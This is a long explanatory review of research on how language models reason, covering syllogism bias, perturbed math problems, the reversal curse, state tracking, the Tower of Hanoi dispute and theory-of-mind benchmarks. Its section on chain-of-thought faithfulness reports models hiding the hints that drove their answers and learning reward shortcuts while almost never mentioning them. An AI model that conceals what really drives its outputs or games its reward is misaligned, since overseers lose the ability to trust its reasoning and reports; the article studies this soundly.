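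Language models could easily acquire the same habit. In ordinary text, writers mostly argue for conclusions that they and their readers find plausible, so plausibility helps predict whether an argument will be accepted as correct. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found reasoning mechanisms inside language models that did not depend on content but were entangled with the models' knowledge of the world.

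Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, including versions with made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons". They measured belief bias as a difference in accuracy:

bias = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, scored 82.0% when they agreed and 35.2% when they conflicted, a gap of about 47 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%. The average gap was 10.8 points.

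The figure for Llama looks like strong evidence of belief bias, but it probably isn't. Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions with made-up words as unbelievable, and their totals imply this distribution:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 18 | 20 |
| Unbelievable or meaningless conclusion | 58 | 64 |

A program that rejected every argument without reading it would show a "belief bias" of 52 points, even though it has no beliefs. Validity matches believability in 82 arguments, of which 18 are valid and believable and 64 are invalid and unbelievable. The program would get 64 of these right, or 78%. It would get only 20 of the other 78 right, or 26%. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like this program, since it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. It also gave the same answer to the ordinary and made-up versions of an argument 92% of the time, so the content seems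 to have had little effect on its answers.

A better test makes the model choose between conclusions, so that a habit of rejecting arguments gives no advantage. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites an experiment of this kind by Bertolazzi and colleagues (2024), in which models favoured plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises, so the effect was real in the models of that time. Strong models have largely lost this bias in simple syllogisms. Six of the 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested were more than 95% accurate, and all of them are now old.

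It is also hard to separate habit from inference when testing whether a model can tell if a set of conditions can all be true. Suppose Ana or Ben will come to dinner, Cara comes if Ana does, and Ben and Cara never come together. These conditions are compatible, because Ana and Cara could come without Ben. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that models could score deceptively well by answering "compatible" too often. The test therefore also required an example that met the conditions (for the dinner, a guest list), which a model can't supply by habit.

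*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a specific remedy for content effects. A language model translates each argument into logical formulas, and a conventional theorem prover then judges whether the conclusion follows. The prover has no information about roses or whales, so their properties can't influence its judgment, but the language model can still mistranslate the argument.

### Small changes to familiar problems

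A perturbation test changes a problem in a way that shouldn't affect a competent solver. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. One version also added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. Such a problem might read, "Mina picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, but three of them are smaller than the rest. How many apples does she have?" The answer is 27. A model that has learned to subtract whenever a number follows "but" will answer 24.

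The added clause reduced accuracy by up to 65% in models from 2024. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied its own changes to the same 100 problems. Distracting material still caused a collapse in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but in none of the other models tested. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format.

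*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler problem. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? He has seven, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, and changing the numbers makes the problem no harder.

But GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another, over 60 attempts at each. Nezhurina and colleagues also asked control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. The models answered these reliably, including the one about girls, whose answer is also M + 1. So they could add and count Alice as a girl, but often failed to work out that the original question required both.

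The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did better on average, though their accuracy still varied with the numbers in the problem. In another experiment, Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on problems of this type, and it went from solving none to solving them well. A high score on a published problem may therefore come from training on that problem.

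By 2026, models differed greatly in how much accuracy they lost when a problem was altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of problems from a difficult American school competition in 13 ways. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, about the same as for two much smaller open models (47% and 53%). Opus 4.6 was a leading model at the time, so its result is hard to attribute to a lack of mathematical ability. A model also has to decode the altered text before it can solve the problem, so it can fail before attempting the mathematics.

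Models have more trouble with changes that make the task itself faulty. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) gave AI agents scientific tasks with several stages and introduced faults along the way. GPT-5.6 got 96% of the unaltered tasks right, but its accuracy fell by 31 percentage points when a task contained an invalid premise. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower on the unaltered tasks but lost less accuracy. When the researchers altered the data or statistical evidence, all eight models lost between 34 and 53 points, although their progress through the tasks fell by less than 4 points. The agents mostly carried on to the end and reached wrong results.

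A solver should ignore an irrelevant clause, but notice a false premise and object to it. Practice on well-made problems teaches a model to ignore distractions, because the right answer depends on doing so, but it doesn't teach the model to object, because every problem has a solution. This may be why the better of the two models lost more accuracy when a premise was invalid. Grading that rewards guessing has a similar effect, since it also teaches a model that there is always an answer to give.

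### Facts that a model can't reverse or combine

Someone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can also say who her son is. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%.

The cause is the direction of training. When a model learns to predict the words that follow "Tom Cruise's mother is", training raises the probability of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after that phrase, but not the probability of "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". Few texts start from her name, so the model is rarely trained in that direction. According to Song and colleagues, later work found that BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, doesn't have this problem. Adding reversed sentences to the training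 text also helps.

Models' failure to reverse a learned fact is closer to a failure of memory than of logic, though it is usually classed as a failure of logic. Berglund and colleagues found that models could make the reverse inference when the original statement was in the prompt. The models had learned the rule that if a woman is a man's mother, he is her son, but they couldn't recall a stored fact when asked for it in reverse. Like other failures of recall, this one can lead to invented facts.

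Combining facts is a different problem, because a model may be able to recall each fact separately and still fail to connect them. The question "In which country was the composer of *Boléro* born?" takes two steps, from *Boléro* to Maurice Ravel and from Ravel to France. To answer immediately, the model has to identify Ravel partway through its layers, the successive stages of calculation in the network, and then retrieve his birthplace in the layers that remain. If it identifies him too late, or if the later layers don't give access to his birthplace, it may name a country that is only plausible.

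Writing "The composer was Ravel" before answering removes this difficulty, because the name becomes part of the text and the model can start again from its first layer. Song and colleagues note that a chain of thought improves this kind of reasoning. A chain of thought is less obviously helpful with reversal, since a model can't write down a name it can't retrieve, although it can think of candidates and check each one in the direction it learned. In Queen and Zou's tests of newer models, both failures had weakened but not disappeared.

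### Losing track over many steps

A ball is under the left-hand cup of three. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and right. The ball moves to the middle, then to the right, then back to the left. Researchers call keeping an accurate record of a situation as events change it "state tracking". The story about Priya's keys also requires state tracking.

A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential calculations before it produces the next token. If it has to give the ball's final position immediately, a long enough series of swaps will exceed that limit. A reasoning model can write down the position after each swap, which turns one long problem into many short ones. But it can make a mistake on any line, and that mistake carries over to the next.

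Old information can also interfere with new. Suppose an inventory lists paint on shelf four, and later updates change this to nails and then rope. All three entries remain in the text, so the model has to prioritize the latest one whenever it needs to know what is on the shelf. Song and colleagues report that earlier information disrupts the retrieval of later updates much more in language models than in people. They attribute the models' weak working memory partly to attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens. On complex tasks, they suggest, attention is spread too thinly.

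Queen and Zou found that newer models had mostly stopped overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, while their trouble with instructions spread over several turns had lessened but not disappeared. However, finding a fact that never changes is easier than tracking one that does, because there are no outdated versions for the model to confuse with the current one.

Even a very low error rate can ruin a long task, because the chances of getting each step right multiply if errors are independent. The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example because its length is easy to calculate. The player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With d discs this takes at least 2^d − 1 moves:

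| Discs | Moves | Perfect run at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reports the best-known experiment on this problem. They chose the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles because they could raise the difficulty gradually and check every move with a program. One of the other puzzles involves swapping two rows of checkers, and another involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In the last, people and their bodyguards cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's bodyguard unless their own is present.

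On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium-sized ones the reasoning models did better, and on the largest both failed completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Its accuracy fell steeply at around eight discs and was zero by ten.

Two further findings suggested that an accumulation of small errors did not fully explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room to write much more. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi also made little difference to the size at which they failed.

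Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures reflected the length of the required answers rather than poor reasoning. A complete solution for many discs is extremely long, and some models stopped partway, writing that this was to save space. Models succeeded when asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Apple's program had marked the models wrong for failing to solve it.

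The objection about the river puzzle is correct, so those cases have to be discarded. The output limit explains less. If a move takes about eight tokens, the 1,023 moves for ten discs take about 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 if the model drafts the list and then copies it out, and the limit was 64,000. By this rough estimate, the limit would become a serious obstacle at about 12 discs, but Claude had already failed by ten. Some of the failures at ten discs could be due to a decision to stop early or, as the table shows, to small errors.

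The programs that the models wrote contradict Apple's results less than Lawsen's title implies. They show that the models could produce the method. The models failed at carrying it out step by step through hundreds of moves, and in Apple's own test they failed even when they were given the algorithm.

One result survives all of these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which has a solution in 11 moves. Neither the output limit nor accumulated small errors explains this failure well. Familiarity may account for the difference, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and this form of the river puzzle is much less common. But the puzzles also differ in other ways, such as the river puzzle's requirement that each move satisfy rules about everyone on both banks.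 Nezhurina and colleagues criticise Apple's design on similar grounds, because enlarging a puzzle changes its difficulty as well as its length. Changing the numbers in the problem about Alice doesn't affect its difficulty or its length.

The result also comes from models now several generations old. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the collapse came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He works for OpenAI and gave no new measurements, but the claim fits what the newer models have done in mathematics. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a critic of claims about machine reasoning, agrees that newer models can follow more steps, though he calls the improvement uneven. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory at New York University published results similar to Apple's, wants systems that can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever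 that ability is called. By that standard, the important measure is the error rate per step, which a model can now lower by writing and running a program.

### When the written steps aren't the reason

A chain of thought can contradict the answer that follows it. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* gives an example from a study at Arizona State University. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, a Gemini model wrote that 1776 is a leap year because it is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year, then concluded that it was a normal year. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly when the reporter tried the question.

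A reader can see some faults in a chain of thought, but it can also be consistent, persuasive and unrelated to how the model reached its answer. The usual test for this is to plant a hint in the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the change. The tester then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention hints in the prompt that influenced their answers. In one version, the prompt included several solved examples whose right answer was always option A, and the models then chose A more often on new questions. In some conditions, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed a hint, only one mentioned it.

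One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without a hint, the model wrote that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box in football and answered yes. With a hint towards no, it wrote that "eighteen" probably came from another sport and answered no. The hint changed both the answer and what the model wrote about football.

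Reasoning models did better, but they still usually failed to mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where an unintended shortcut earned a high score. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

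Training gives some reason to doubt that a model's written steps reflect its underlying computation. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a correct final answer, regardless of the steps written before it. Pavel Izmailov, who was part of Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that he doubts such training encourages faithful chains of thought. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, treats the faithfulness of written reasoning as an open question.

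Other experiments interfere with the steps. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics problems. Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. In a 2024 study from New York University, even strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. Extra tokens let a network do more computation, whatever the tokens mean.

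These experiments don't all support the same conclusion. If removing a step doesn't change the answer, the step may only have been redundant. A proof that contains two independent arguments for the same lemma still holds if one is removed, and both may have been good reasons for believing the lemma. The results with dots and irrelevant steps show that readable content isn't always necessary, but they come from particular tasks and models. For instance, dots would not have helped DeepSeek-R1 count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because it needed the letters it wrote out.

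Hints are also a special case, because following one takes almost no work. When a model can't solve a problem without writing, at least some of what it writes has to contribute to the answer. Outsiders can't easily check how much this limits false reasoning in the leading models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead.

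A model may have no accurate account of its own calculation to give. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Its training text described this school method but not the network's own. In such cases, false reasoning overlaps with invented facts because the model presents a plausible false statement about its own calculation as fact.

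## Can models work out what other people believe and intend?

The story about Priya's keys is a version of the Sally–Anne task, which psychologists have used with children since the 1980s. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. At about age four, children usually start to answer correctly that Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly without thinking about Sally. A language model could also pass by repeating the answer from the famous story, so careful testers add versions in which Sally watches Anne move the marble and the right answer is the box.

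### Early successes and the changes that undid them

*Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first tests of this kind on language models. Kosinski gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks, each with matched stories in which the character's belief was true. The oldest models solved none, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, roughly the level of a six-year-old. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills, but allowed for other explanations.

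In 2023 Ullman found that small changes to such stories sharply reduced GPT-3's accuracy. In one version the container was transparent, so the character could see what was in it. In another, the question was about a different character's belief. These changes would not mislead most adults, and Ullman concluded that many of the model's earlier successes came from learned patterns in the text.

A wrong answer about a transparent container could mean that the model doesn't represent beliefs, or that it didn't infer that people can see through the container. Pi and colleagues examined the second possibility by prompting models to make that inference, and some of the failures went away. Some of the failures Ullman found may therefore have come from a gap in common sense about seeing.

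In 2024 Strachan and colleagues compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a wide range of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on many of them, but was weaker at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 seemed better at this, but follow-up tests suggested that it simply tended to assume speakers were ignorant, which is the right answer in a faux pas story.

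Babarczy and colleagues directly tested whether stories about minds are harder for models than other stories that require inference, which none of these earlier results shows. In one of their stories about minds, a soldier is captured by enemies who expect him to lie about where his army's tanks are. He tells them the truth so that they will look elsewhere. In one of the physical stories, a burglar steps carefully over an alarm beam, then treads on a small animal, which runs out, and the alarm sounds. The researchers also used stories about real animals and about invented ones, and scored each explanation from 0 to 2.

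GPT-4o did about as well as the 30 university students tested. Both averaged at least 1.84 on the stories about minds, physical events and real animals, but on those about invented animals the students averaged 1.52 and GPT-4o 1.43. GPT-4o therefore had difficulty with the stories where general knowledge was little help. The four weaker models did worse on minds than on physical events, and worst on invented animals. Their trouble with minds could partly reflect longer inferences, since a double bluff may take more steps to explain than a false alarm.

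### Reasoning models and the opposite mistake

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because newer models may have seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, as well as Claude with reasoning switched on and off. All were nearly perfect on the standard Sally–Anne stories.

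On ten of the 14 questions about altered stories, Claude earned full marks with reasoning and 7 out of 10 without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude already had the ability and that reasoning makes a model more likely to use it.

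The other four questions came from two stories that no model fully solved. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. In both stories Adu can see the flower as soon as he comes back, so he should look in its new place. The models mostly chose the old place. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the second story a "classic false belief task".

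De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. Claude's summary also fits a simpler explanation, that the model recognised a familiar test and gave the usual answer. The stories may encourage the mistake, since they end by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away.

Results from a larger benchmark, which de Haan and colleagues take from work by Kim and colleagues, make the second explanation more likely. The benchmark contains reworded stories in which characters have false or true beliefs:

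| Model | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on true beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

GPT-4o often credited characters with knowledge they didn't have, while o1-preview often denied them knowledge they did have. A program that always named the place where the character left the object would show a more extreme version of o1-preview's pattern. At higher effort, o3-mini moved towards this pattern, though its average score didn't change. The full version of o1 did not, since its score on true beliefs rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but their scores show that success on false beliefs alone is weak evidence, because a model can achieve it by assuming that people are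 ignorant.

### Beliefs about beliefs

People also reason about what one person thinks another person thinks. Psychologists count the layers, so "Lily thinks the pepper is in the pantry" is a first-order belief and "Lucas thinks that Lily thinks it is in the pantry" is second-order. A zero-order question is only about where the pepper is.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three benchmarks. One benchmark, HiToM, includes questions about beliefs up to the fourth order. The table gives the share of HiToM questions that each model in two pairs answered correctly. One pair is Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, and the other is DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

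| Order | Qwen3-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Reasoning helped Qwen3-32B at every order of belief, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was much less accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on the higher-order questions. V3's accuracy hardly changed after the first order, so not every model does much worse when questions add layers of belief.

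Many of these questions also need less understanding of people than they seem to. In one HiToM story, five people start in a bathroom with a pepper. Sophia moves the pepper to a bottle and leaves, and then Jacob leaves. Lily moves it to a pantry and leaves, followed by Lucas. Alexander then moves it to a suitcase and leaves last. The question is where Alexander thinks Lucas thinks Lily thinks the pepper is. Lily left before the other two, when the pepper was in the pantry, so the answer is the pantry.

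The same rule works for a chain of any length, as long as everyone sees the others leave, nobody talks about the pepper later, and people assume it stays where they last saw it. If person i leaves at time tᵢ and L(t) is the pepper's location at time t, the answer is L(min(t₁, …, tₖ)). A model that found this rule could answer fourth-order questions by reading a timeline. Some HiToM stories include people who lie, and the rule is not enough for those.

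Gong and colleagues also report that longer reasoning can make answers worse. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, scored 0.481 with no limit on its reasoning and 0.706 when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were mostly very long, clustering between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. The researchers conclude that long deliberation, which helps in mathematics, can harm social reasoning.

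The limit on output may be a more ordinary explanation. The researchers capped replies at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, or about 8,200 to 10,200 characters at four to five characters per token. R1's wrong answers cluster in that range. If the cap cut a model off before it reached an answer, stopping its reasoning earlier would raise its score on any subject. The results do show that these models often used their available tokens badly, but they are weak evidence that thinking longer about people is harmful in itself.

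R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691 when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. One printed example has 15 options. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, models given options looked for reasons to justify them instead of working through the story. This could interfere with any multiple-choice test.

### Earlier beliefs and the user's own beliefs

Conversation often depends on what someone used to think. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) generated dialogues in which a character changes their mind at a planned point. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. Models then answer questions about what Alex believed before the change, what Alex believes after it, and when the change happened. Each question has four options, so random guessing would be right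 25% of the time.

When a person's belief had changed, six models averaged 63.9% on questions about the current belief and 27.7% on questions about the earlier one. Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 40.9% on earlier beliefs. Yet the models identified when the change happened 67.5% of the time, so they had usually detected it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1% on earlier beliefs, well below the roughly 25% it would have scored by guessing if it had merely lost track of them. This suggests that something biased it toward a wrong answer, most likely the new belief.

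Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a memory problem in which recent information crowds out older information. They didn't ask comparable questions about objects, such as where a parcel was before someone moved it, so the results can't show whether beliefs are harder to recall than other facts that change. The six models they tested were all small or old, and none was a reasoning model.

Separating belief from knowledge is a different skill. A person can believe something false but can't know it, and a listener should be able to report someone's belief without endorsing it. Suzgun and colleagues tested this in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). If a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it, the right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when the belief was true, but only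 64.4% when it was false. The newer models in the study averaged 95% when the false belief belonged to someone else and 62.6% when it belonged to the user.

The models probably treated the user's question as a request to check the fact. Training encourages models to correct false claims, which here interferes with simply reporting what the user believes. Poor state tracking doesn't explain this difference, because the user has just stated the belief and nothing has changed since. An inability to represent false beliefs doesn't explain it either, because the models could usually report other people's false beliefs.

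### Acting on what someone believes

In a position paper on theory of mind benchmarks, Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others think or do) from functional theory of mind (using that prediction to choose one's own actions well). A model that correctly says a customer doesn't know about a delay, then writes to the customer as if they did, has only literal theory of mind.

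*SimpleToM* (2024), by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, tests whether models can use what they infer about a person's beliefs to predict and judge that person's actions. In one story, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary takes the closed can to the till. Models could usually say that Mary doesn't know about the mould. They were less reliable at predicting that she would pay for the crisps, and worse still at judging whether paying was reasonable. The models of that time could therefore infer a belief and then fail to use it when the next question depended on it.

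Later models have reduced this gap, at least in simple settings. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to make characters believe things by controlling what they saw. To make Liam believe falsely that Ava is in the break room, for example, a model could bring both of them there, send Liam out, and then move Ava. The researchers also turned each task into questions about a finished story in which the goal had been achieved. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

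| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Created the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The models scored about equally well on the questions but very differently when they had to act. Only GPT-5 did better than a sample of 40 people, and that comparison is rough because the people used a click-and-drag display. GPT-5 acted successfully in 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong and failed in 62 whose questions it got right, so a model's answers about beliefs can be a poor guide to how it will use those beliefs when it acts.

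Failing to act isn't always a social failure, because acting requires the model to plan several moves that together meet every goal, while it can answer the questions one by one. Creating true beliefs also takes planning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about six times as high there as when it had to hide something from a character. Hiding something therefore adds its own difficulty, though part of that may come from having to make the moves in a particular order.

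Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a game with no familiar story for models to recognise. Two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon, who see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" and must choose the same one without communicating. If each knows the other's job, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's job, the surgeon can only go by their own, so both should choose "scalpel". If neither knows the other's job, the researchers expect them to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

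Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two versions. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, did so only 20–30% of the time in the second, which is poor but above the 6% (1 in 16) that two players would get by choosing at random. When they failed, it was usually because the tailor overlooked how little the surgeon knew. In the third version, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew.

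The third version is the hardest to interpret, because Rocca and colleagues had not yet tested people, who might not settle on "bicycle" either. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so its own associations between words and jobs may have helped it. But the researchers found many games in which a model correctly described what both players knew and still chose a word that didn't match its partner's, so better tracking of that knowledge would not have been enough.

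### A program that keeps the record

If many social errors come from losing track of the story, a model should improve when something else tracks it. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* with a system called PDDL-MIND. They compared three hypotheses about why models fail. The first is that the model misreads the story, for instance by mistaking who moved an object, which they call a parsing failure. The second is a failure of state tracking, in which the model reads each event correctly but loses the overall situation as events accumulate. The third is that the model has an accurate record but still draws the wrong conclusion about what someone believes or wants.

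PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a notation for describing actions by their conditions and effects. Yi and colleagues used it to write a small set of rules for actions such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling. For example, a person must be at the cupboard to open it, and afterwards the cupboard is open and the person has seen everything inside.

The system works in four steps:

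1. A language model lists the people, places and objects in the story and where they are at the start.
2. It translates the story into a sequence of actions.
3. An ordinary program applies the actions in order. It ignores any action whose conditions aren't met and updates the situation after each of the others.
4. The language model receives the resulting record, including what people have seen and heard, and answers the question.

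In the story about Priya, the program would leave the move to Sam's coat out of her record, because she wasn't there to see it.

Yi and colleagues also tested two partial versions of the system. In one, the language model had to write its own rules for the actions. In the other, it used the researchers' rules to translate the story, but the program didn't check the actions or supply the states. MMToM-QA asks about the beliefs and goals of one person moving around a home, while MuMa-ToM involves several people who act and talk. The results for GPT-4o were:

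| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| With rules written by the model | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| With the researchers' rules, but no checked states | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Full system, with checked states | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

On a third benchmark, the conversation-based FanToM, GPT-4o improved from 45.3% to about 80%, compared with 87.5% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, from 69.4% to 90.9% on MMToM-QA and from 58.6% to 88.6% on MuMa-ToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail these benchmarks mainly because they parse and track state unreliably, and less because they fail to reason about beliefs.

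### How far the result reaches

Translating the story improved GPT-4o's scores more than checking the states did. Translation contributed 16.0 of the 26.9 points gained on MMToM-QA and 37.8 of the 47.0 gained on MuMa-ToM. If the two stages separate the causes as intended, much of GPT-4o's difficulty was in extracting the events from the prose, before it had to keep a long record accurate.

The researchers' rules may contain part of the solution, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect how well the rules fit the tests. But GPT-4o reached 74.9% and 78.9% when it wrote its own rules, so the researchers' rules can't explain all of the gain. On MuMa-ToM, they account for about 10 of the 47 points gained.

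A more serious problem is that the record lists who has seen and heard what, and working that out is a large part of any false-belief task. Once a model has a note that Priya last saw the keys in the drawer, it has little left to infer. The experiment's "state tracking" therefore includes some of what psychologists call theory of mind.

The gains also varied by type of question, which further complicates the conclusion. On MMToM-QA, the full system mainly helped models work out people's goals. It raised GPT-4o's score on goals from 43.5% with chain of thought alone to 85.7%, but its score on beliefs only from 85.3% to 91.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 51.5% to 89.0% on goals and showed no gain on beliefs (93.3% before, 92.7% after). On MuMa-ToM, the system also helped GPT-4o with beliefs, raising its score from 57.8% to 88.7%.

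An improvement also doesn't prove that the remedy addressed the original fault. A clear list of what each person saw might help even a model that can already track this but struggles to infer people's goals from it. AutoToM, an earlier system that repeatedly builds and revises explicit models of what characters think, scored 83.0% on MMToM-QA and 81.4% on MuMa-ToM. Two remedies aimed at different faults both brought large improvements, so neither result identifies the fault.

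Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the full system's remaining errors, 20 from each of these two benchmarks. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. In one case, the model had classed a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of a container, so the program didn't allow a man called David to open it, and the record left out what he saw. In the other 27, the record was correct, but GPT-4o still drew the wrong conclusion about a belief, a goal, or what would have happened in other circumstances.

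In one of those 27, Karen opens and closes a fridge, then opens a microwave containing a bag of chips and closes that too. The question is whether she is more likely to be looking for chips or a remote control. GPT-4o wrote that Karen had left the chips and might want something else, but still answered chips, because nothing she did pointed to a remote control.

It missed how strongly Karen's leaving the chips suggests that she wanted the remote. Suppose the two goals were equally likely at first, and that someone who wanted chips would take them 95% of the time on seeing them. Karen would then leave them 5% of the time if she wanted chips and close to 100% of the time if she wanted the remote, so the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the remote.

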